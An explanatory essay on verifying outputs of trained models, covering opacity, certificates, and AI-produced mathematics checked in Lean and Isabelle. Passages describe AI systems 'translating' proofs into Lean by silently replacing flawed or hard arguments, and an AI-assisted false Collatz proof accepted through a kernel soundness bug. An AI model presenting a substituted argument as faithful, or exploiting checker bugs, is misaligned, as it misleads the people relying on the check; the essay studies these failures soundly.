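# Whether people can verify the outputs of the machine learning systems they build

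## What the builders of a trained model know, and what verifying an output requires

In machine learning, people write a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until a computer program's outputs fit a body of data. The weights, rather than rules written by people, then determine how the program turns an input into an output. The resulting program is called a trained model. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. People now rely on trained models for protein structures, medical diagnoses and mathematical proofs, and the philosopher Claus Beisbart asks in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) whether they are justified in believing the models' outputs.

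Verifying a claim means finding grounds for accepting it that do not depend on trusting its source. With an ordinary program, the programmers can usually supply such grounds by pointing to the line of code responsible for an output, which anyone who reads code can check. The builders of a trained model are in a different position because they wrote only part of what determines its behaviour.

### What people write and what training sets

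A payroll program deducts 20% because a programmer typed 0.2. In machine learning, people write an architecture, which is the form of the computation with blanks for the weights. They also write an objective, which scores how far the outputs are from the right answers, and an update rule, which changes the weights to improve that score, and they choose the data. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes a network as a mapping y = f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights, and describes learning as finding the θ that best approximates the function people want. People therefore choose f but not the values in θ.

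The usual update rule is some version of gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much a slight increase would improve or worsen the score, then moves the weight a little in the direction that improves it. It repeats this many times.

A standard toy task shows the division of labour. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1 (programmers call this "exclusive or"). No formula of the form y = a·x1 + b·x2 + c can do it. Under any such formula, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the task wants totals of 0 and 2. Chao Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning — Deep Learning Book 6.1*, gives the geometric version: the cases that should come out as 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A network with two intermediate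 quantities, or hidden units, succeeds:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Training reaches a weight like −2 through repeated updates. Suppose it has already found the other weights and this one stands at −1. For the inputs (1, 1) the network then gives 2 − 1 = 1, where the right answer is 0. If the objective is the squared error, its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × error × h2 = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.25, the update lowers the weight by 0.5, to −1.5, and the output falls to 0.5. The next update takes the weight to −1.75. Each further update halves the remaining error, so the weight approaches −2. The other three cases don't change this weight, since h2 is 0 in all of them. The builders specified the form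 of the equations, the squared error and the step size, and training computed the −2 from these and the data.

Here the builders can still work out everything the network does. The table covers every input the task allows. They can also read the rule from the weights: h1 counts the ones, h2 detects when there are two, and subtracting h2 twice cancels the count in that case.

Even so, the table shows only how the network handles four cases. The network outputs 1 for (0.5, 0.5), although neither input is 1, and −4 for (3, 3). A different network, y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), also gets all four cases right, but it outputs 0 for both of those pairs. Training on the four cases cannot favour one network over the other, because both have a perfect score. Real training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them together, so the final network depends partly on the starting weights.

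Testing every possible input and reading the weights both become impractical as systems grow. A greyscale image 28 pixels on a side, a common format for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 by now. A modest digit-reading network with 100 hidden units has 79,510 weights to read, none of them labelled with what it does.

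Almost all of those images are visual noise, and the builders care only about the ones that look like digits. Nobody can write down which ones those are, which is a large part of why people train a model for this task. The exclusive-or task came with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, which fitted into four rows. When there is a specification, a proof can sometimes cover a vast number of inputs without trying them one at a time. The digit task comes only with examples, so there is nothing to prove until someone writes a specification.

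### Having the weights and understanding them

The builders of a trained model hold its training data, can print any weight, and can trace an output back through every multiplication and addition that produced it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose built an argument on this access in a 2023 essay, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes and answers in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope and Belrose call neural networks "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". They argue that parents rely on role models, rewards and punishments, with uneven results, because nobody can read or rewrite a child's synapses. With a network, an optimisation algorithm can calculate exactly how to change the weights to produce a desired change in behaviour. In their account, developers can also test a model in many simulated situations and reset it after each one, which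 makes the experiments perfectly reproducible and keeps the model from adapting to them.

The toy network supports this argument, but only as an argument about control. The calculation that moved the weight to −2 did not use the fact that h2 detects two ones. Access is less helpful for verification. The same calculation used only four inputs, and the output at (0.5, 0.5) played no part in it. A builder with full access can look up that output in a second if they think to check it.

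Byrnes agrees that anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes), which nobody can do even for a mouse brain. But he thinks it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why the model answered "apple" to some prompt and not "banana". That figure was a guess, made in 2023. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, aims to shorten that time. By comparison, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could very probably explain why quickly, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain an odd behaviour in it within minutes. Some software bugs do take person-years of work, but Byrnes suggests they make good stories partly because they are so rare. Nate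 Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same reply in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, writing that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. He counted having the weights as a reason for hope and the slowness of interpretability research as a reason against it.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write by hand a program that could imitate an adult mind. He proposed writing a simpler program and teaching it. He wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it would do. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing also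 asked how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, valid only for a while, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In present-day terms, the update rule stays fixed and the weights change.

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes checkers programs that scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces. From time to time, such a program stopped playing and worked out which weighting best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener, a mathematician who had founded cybernetics, concluded that the technique takes away from the designer "an effective understanding of many of the stages"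 by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He thought people might eventually understand any machine they build, but possibly long after it had finished its task, when criticism no longer helps.

Wiener's conclusion goes further than his example. The factors in a checkers program had names, so anyone who looked up the weight on mobility knew what it measured. Wiener could also explain why the programs were clumsy in the end game, because they used one strategy throughout and it no longer suited a nearly empty board. The hidden units of a modern network have no names until somebody works out what they respond to, so his general statement fits the models of 2026 better than the ones he had seen. Beisbart makes a similar claim about current systems, writing that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give the outputs they do for a given input, or why some models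 perform so well on new data.

### Opacity

Philosophers call this difficulty opacity. Many start from a definition that Paul Humphreys (2009) wrote for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the "epistemically relevant elements" of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. On this definition, the exclusive-or network is transparent to anyone who has followed the table, while a large network is opaque to its builders today. Better tools might disprove the further claim that a large network is essentially opaque to human beings.

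Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, showed that the weak point of this definition of opacity is the word "relevant". If the whole computation counts as one element, nothing is hidden, because its result is on the screen. If each addition counts as an element, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed a repair that amounts to calling a process opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks the definition is too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know *and to understand why* its outcomes arise.

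The wider definition of opacity is better for trained models. A person could do the digit network's 79,400 multiplications by hand in about 220 hours, at ten seconds each. This would confirm that the computer had calculated correctly, but it would not explain why the network classified the image as a 7. By the wider definition, a trained model is opaque when people can read its weights but cannot work out from them why it gives the outputs it gives.

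In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training in the people affected, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. Disclosure removes the first, and experts can make up for the second. The third, which is the kind at issue here, affects the builders as much as anyone. Burrell attributed it to a mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and the demands of human-scale reasoning.

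In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel set aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asked what skilled users could still know. One of her cases is the Large Hadron Collider, where a sorting procedure keeps only 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors pick up each second. Physicists considered using neural networks, which are faster, for the sorting. Nobody would then be able to reconstruct why the network had judged a particular collision uninteresting, and some physicists called that prospect a nightmare.

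Creel divides transparency into three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or high-level set of rules, a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, on that hardware and with those data.

A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, and reading the program would not reveal the error. Builders of a neural network can trace how each unit responds to a given image, at least if the network is small. They also know the learning algorithm, because they wrote it. But Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency for the algorithm the network learns, because they can watch every unit respond and still not know what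 rules the network uses to sort images.

### Verifying an output, verifying a model, understanding a model

A model's opacity does not by itself prevent people from verifying its outputs. Suppose a model reports that 8,633 has the factors 89 and 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, and the check would be just as good if the factors had come from a lucky guess. The factors act as a certificate, which is extra information delivered with an answer that lets others check the answer with little work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains that when finding a result is separate from checking it, an error in the untrusted finder can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

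Verifying a *model* is harder than verifying a single output, because the claim also covers outputs the model has not yet given, such as "it never outputs a wrong factor" or "it classifies 98% of handwritten digits correctly". A four-row table was enough to verify the exclusive-or network, but larger networks require a proof about a whole range of inputs or a test on a sample. A sample supports conclusions only about similar cases.

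Understanding a model means being able to explain why it produces its outputs. A person can understand a model without approving of it. Someone who fully understands the exclusive-or network, for example, knows that its output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then falls, but whether that behavior is acceptable depends on what the network is for.

Humphreys points out that philosophers have long asked how much understanding people need to verify the outputs of scientific instruments, whose users may know little of what happens between input and display. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone understands the process. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) takes a more demanding view, arguing that understanding is what lets a scientific community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures,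 including those of the systems it relies on. Confirming that an AI system is reliable requires a check that does not depend entirely on that system, and until people can confirm its reliability independently, the check needs humans who understand.

Verification is independent by definition. It does not require understanding the model, since a person can multiply 89 by 97 to check a factorization without knowing how the model works. The case for requiring an understanding of the claim and the check is much stronger, because a person who did not know what a factor was could not tell whether the multiplication confirmed the claim.

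### Claim, checked object and verdict

Eigner and colleagues identify what a check can miss by dividing it into three parts: the claim, which is what someone asserts, usually in words; the checked object (they call it the artefact), which is what someone gave to the checking tool, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation; and the verdict, which is what the tool reports. A good tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the checked object. Lean, for instance, is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But no tool ensures that the checked object matches the claim. If the object states a different theorem or uses a different part of the data, the verdict can be correct for that object without establishing the claim.

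In their worked example, run on 21 October 2026, an AI agent checked the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum, at x = 1, is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. The claim is therefore false if "0.37" means exactly 37/100, but true if it means a figure rounded to two places. The agent wrote out both readings before it called any tool. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic algebra, refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a numerical and symbolic package, found the value at x = 1 but could not show that it was the maximum, so it left both readings undecided. Which result applies depends on what the claim's author meant, and more computing will not reveal that.

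The other claim was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. All three tools confirmed it. MATLAB's direct test first returned "Unable to prove", so the agent's code split the numbers into six classes by their remainder on division by 6 and had MATLAB check each class. The six classes clearly cover every n, but the code stated this only in a comment, which MATLAB did not check.

Adding more tools does little to close the gap between claim and checked object, because two systems that encode the same misreading of a claim will agree. Comparison helps more with the other gap. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Such disagreement is very informative, but agreement is less so because independently written programs are known to fail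 in correlated ways, as Eigner and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that one AI wrote the formulations for all three tools in their own trial, that the trial covered two simple claims, and that they have not measured how often their procedure catches a mismatch. The distinction between the two gaps does not depend on how well the procedure works.

The same scheme applies to trained models. Suppose the builders of a model claim that it reads handwritten digits, after testing it on 10,000 labelled images and finding that it got 98% of them right. The images are the checked object and the 98% is the verdict, which anyone with the model and the images can recompute. Recomputing it does not show whether the images represent the handwriting the model will process in a post office, which is the other gap. The danger is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the cases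 a model was trained and tested on and those it handles in use.

For checks on research results, Eigner and colleagues recommend changing one thing the result is supposed to depend on and rerunning the check. If the check still passes, it was not using that thing. The same method works on a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. If someone blanks out the digit in an image, leaves the rest unchanged, and the model still gets the answer right, it was relying on something other than the digit.

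## How two AI results in mathematics were checked

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known algebra problem from 1939, is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the casually worded post. Alpöge had found a counterexample with Anthropic's language model, Fable 5. It consists of three polynomials, and anyone who remembers some calculus can check it by hand.

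### A counterexample that anyone can check

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, where each entry is given by a polynomial in the input numbers. Some have an inverse, a second polynomial map that recovers the input from the output. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has the inverse (x, y) → (x, y − x²). A map that sends two different inputs to the same output cannot have an inverse, because the output does not determine the input.

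Calculus provides a local test. The partial derivatives of a map, which measure how fast each output changes with each input, form a square table. The determinant of this table, called the Jacobian determinant, is a single number at each point. Where it is not zero, the map has an inverse at least in a small region around the point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. In one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero derivative m has the form mx + k, and anyone can solve that for x. Alpöge's map has three variables:

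a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y in it vanishes, which leaves a = −1/4, b = 0 and c = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

a = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
b = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
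c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) differs from the previous point only in the signs of x and y. Reversing both signs leaves a unchanged and reverses the signs of b and c, which were already 0. All three points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse.

The other half of the check is that the determinant is constant. One can multiply out the nine partial derivatives, but a substitution is shorter. Where x is not 0, let s = 1/x and t = y + 1/x. The first two outputs then simplify to

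a = t² + st − ct³
b = 4t + 2s − 3ct²

The step from (x, y, z) to (s, t, c) has determinant (−1/x²)(1)(−x³) = x. The step from (s, t, c) to (a, b, c) has determinant t(4 − 6ct) − 2(2t + s − 3ct²) = −2s. The determinant of the whole map is the product of these two, x · (−2s), which is −2 because s = 1/x. This determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, and therefore continuous, so it also equals −2 at x = 0.

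Alpöge's map satisfies the condition of the conjecture and has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. The substitution also shows where the three points come from. Eliminating s from the two formulas gives ct³ − 2t² + bt − 2a = 0, which is a cubic equation in t for a given output. A cubic usually has three roots, so most outputs come from three different inputs.

Nobody had that explanation when the map appeared. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the verification "extremely quick" but wrote that, in this form, the map looks like a massive miracle. Its polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one have to cancel, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post has 1,299, an arithmetical slip). A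 polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. He then gave a more geometric account, based on the fact that a cubic with three different linear factors can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways.

The three polynomials were very hard to find but, like the factors of 8,633, are easy to check. Checking them is enough to verify the result, so readers don't need to understand how Fable found them. Readers still have to trust their own algebra, but other people can repeat it.

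Within about a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle. They wrote the polynomials as formal expressions and used Isabelle to prove that the entries in the table are the partial derivatives, that the determinant is −2, and that the three points share an image. They also extended the result to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. Their proof does not cover the two-variable case, which was still open at the time. AI helped them write the proof, but this matters no more than Fable's part in finding the map, because Isabelle checked every step.

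### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

Only some claims have short certificates. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no list of points could have established it, because it covers infinitely many maps. Mathematicians establish such claims with proofs, and a proof can also serve as a certificate if somebody can check it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, modelled as continuous matter without molecules. Engineers use them for aircraft, and forecasters use them for weather. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a place where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and listed four statements, any one of which would settle the question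 if proved. According to statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth, while according to C and D, it can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave the different statements to separate groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof of C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens (units of text). In the solution, a fluid at rest begins to move under a smooth force and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up, while its energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa,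 who had combined infinitely many well-behaved layers into a singular flow but had not managed to keep the force smooth.

This result is also a counterexample to a rule people hoped was true, but nobody can confirm it by substituting numbers, because the flow has a value at every point in space and every moment before the breakdown, and the claim is about what happens in the limit. Checking it therefore means checking an argument. A second model, GPT‑6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write a version of the argument for the proof assistant Lean.

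In a Lean proof, each step has to follow from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The proof has to include the steps a mathematician would skip by writing "clearly". A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Authors can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap to fill in later, so a person inspecting a Lean proof first checks that no such gaps and no extra axioms remain. As with any certificate, people have to trust the checker, here the kernel, but not the agents that wrote the proof.

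Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and check whether the formal statement, with the definitions it uses, matches what the Clay Institute meant by "smooth", "force" and "finite energy". Quanta Magazine calls this comparison the crucial part of verification that people still have to do. Joseph Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness. Two weeks later Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said the consensus in the community was that the proof is correct, since the Lean code had compiled as expected.

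Until recently, few people would have had the time for such a check. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), John D. Cook used a 2005 rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take a person 132,800 hours, or about 66 working years. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time on a great deal of computing power, but the gap is too large for these two caveats to explain.

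### The written paper and the Lean proof

OpenAI's system has proved the theorem, and the dispute that followed is about the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the 166-page paper with the Lean code and found that the two do not contain the same argument.

One mismatch is in a lemma about solving an equation for an unknown function on a doughnut-shaped surface. The paper splits the known function F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and solves for each wave separately. This involves a division that can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies the waves by |k|^m, and the division can add one more factor of |k|, which leaves about 1/|k|³. The number of pairs k at distance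 r from zero grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough. With three, this argument would fail because the sum of r · 1/r² = 1/r is infinite.

The Lean version assumes five extra derivatives and arrives at 1/|k|⁴, which also has a finite sum, so it proves a weaker estimate than the one in the paper. The same m + 5 appears in several other places in the code. The difference doesn't affect the final theorem, because F is smooth in this part of the proof and so has derivatives of every order. But Lean's kernel never checked the paper's own lemma, so the formal proof doesn't establish whether that lemma is correct.

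The other, larger mismatch is in a bound on a term involving the pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions of the same problem have the same velocity. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities within a certain region. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it does not imply the paper's bound. To prove its bound, the paper cites a theorem from the literature about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead moves to a setting where the corresponding fact is easy to prove, which adds the dependence on steepness. GPT‑6 Astra may have chosen this easier route because Lean does not accept a citation in place of a proof.

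A small experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows how such differences arise. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, along with a wrong proof of it. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the "translation" had compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

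This happens because an AI system that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it can succeed by repairing or replacing an argument as well as by translating it. If the original argument is wrong, only replacing it works. Eigner and colleagues treat stating the same thing as the text and arguing for it in the same way as separate requirements. Accepted code with a faithful statement is enough to show that a result is true, but checking a particular derivation also requires a faithful argument. OpenAI's Lean code states the final theorem faithfully but does not follow the text's argument.

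Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The mismatch makes it harder to learn from the paper, because a mathematician who studies its 166 pages to learn why the fluid breaks down is, in places, reading an argument that Lean did not check. Mathematicians already found the paper difficult to learn from. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof, and that the point of the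 problem had never been only the answer. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper is "not written for humans" and does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he expected it to be useful after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working towards the same result with Alpöge, called it terribly written.

### How often translations go wrong

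Bastounis and colleagues also proved a general result about translation, which starts from the fact that mathematical texts can refer to things that do not exist. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. The text then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A faithful translator should not translate this, because r has no meaning. But Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In a Lean version that uses this function, n is 0, r is 1, and the kernel accepts the identity.

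The problem is easy to spot in that example. In the general case, an arbitrary polynomial from a computer-generated list replaces x₁ + x₂ − n, and the translator has to work out whether the number n exists. No program can do this for every polynomial on the list. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. Even a program with access to a device that solved the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) could not do it. Bastounis and colleagues extend the construction to show that resolving such ambiguities is harder than solving the problems at any fixed level of the standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems.

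This worst-case theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly. It gives no estimate of how often translators fail on the texts that mathematicians write, few of which define a number through an equation that nobody can solve. Human translators would have the same trouble with the list. A careful translator, human or AI, could also add "if such an n exists" to the formal statement and leave the question for the author, although the result would then be conditional, unlike the claim in the text.

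Evidence about ordinary texts has to come from looking at translations. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked through the results and were scathing. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that in the algebraic geometry folder, the system had proved what was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and failed on everything else. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but had left most of that work to other AI systems.

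These comments come from a few readers and cover a few of the books, but they are better evidence of a practical problem than the undecidability theorem. The failure they describe is also worse than the one in the Navier–Stokes code, because the statements themselves were wrong in the textbooks, while in the Navier–Stokes code the formal version of the main theorem was right and the intermediate steps differed.

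AI systems can also help to find mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues describe their own checking of both texts as delicate and highly time-consuming. When they asked ChatGPT about the two passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it identified each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had told it which lemma or bound they were worried about, so it is unclear how well a model would do at searching all 166 pages unprompted.

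### Errors in the checker

Everything so far assumes that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no marked gaps and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it relied on a bug in the kernel.

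Such a bug, called a soundness bug, is the most serious kind a proof assistant can have. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", the formal statement of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts this proof can be made to accept anything. The developers say, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that they had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. They released a corrected version of Lean the same day. They traced the bug to a missing check in the kernel's code and found no flaw in the logical theory behind Lean.

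Lean users can recheck a proof with independent kernels, which other people write from scratch. The best known is nanoda, by Chris Bailey. It did not have Lean's bug, but a week-old version also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its developers had carried over the relevant part of Lean's code.

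The developers concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, but that people who rely on it must keep both programs up to date. The case of lean4lean shows that the checkers must also be truly independent, because a checker that copies part of another will repeat any mistakes in that part. In the release note for the corrected version of Lean (2026), the developers promised to invest in more hardening, testing and independent checkers.

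Such checkers were used on a much larger scale four months later, in November, when Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, by Anthropic's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled, and several independent checkers, some developed separately from Lean's kernel, accepted the whole proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities separately confirmed on 21 November that the formal statement matches the accepted definition of the hypothesis.

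### People who check the statement

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians agree on it. Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is harder. Another of the Millennium Prize Problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that it allows no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence. It gave the material to an outside committee of five physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

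The committee's main task was to check whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof agree with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matches the informal text. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described these checks as under way in the committee's statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, and the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The Lean code has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages of ordinary prose that came with the code.

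In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory is Yang–Mills theory. No kernel would have caught this problem. The physicists formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The physicists also found that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Mint names Tadeusz Balaban, whose techniques from the 1980s the proof builds on.

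Peter Woit of Columbia University thinks the theorem is still not the one OpenAI announced. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the prize problem, written by Jaffe and Edward Witten. The description excludes "weak existence", an argument that approximations to the theory have some limit, unless the author also establishes properties of that limit, such as the mass gap. Woit holds that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense, and he repeated the objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* after the committee released the remaining material. Jaffe was on the committee and accepted the proof. The disagreement is over what "existence" must mean before OpenAI can claim half of a Millennium Prize problem, and running Lean again would not help settle it.

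### More results than readers

Five leading physicists took about two weeks to check a single theorem to their satisfaction. In the same month as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI put 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts into a public repository. Eigner and colleagues report that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related papers and that about 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations. OpenAI warns in the repository that some of the others "could have issues".

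Some of the papers in OpenAI's release came with Lean code. The Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, counted 722 papers in the release. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake, so the formalised results are much safer in this respect, but only as far as their formal statements match the papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before they draw conclusions from it, and notes that by mid-November nobody had done so systematically for the release.

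## How a small collision-avoidance network was proved to obey its rules

A trained model is a mathematical object, so people can prove theorems about it. A standard example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which engineers developed around a table that turns sensor measurements into steering advice. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks as a possible replacement. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that prototypes of these networks obey several rules for every input in a stated range, and found an input for which a network breaks another rule.

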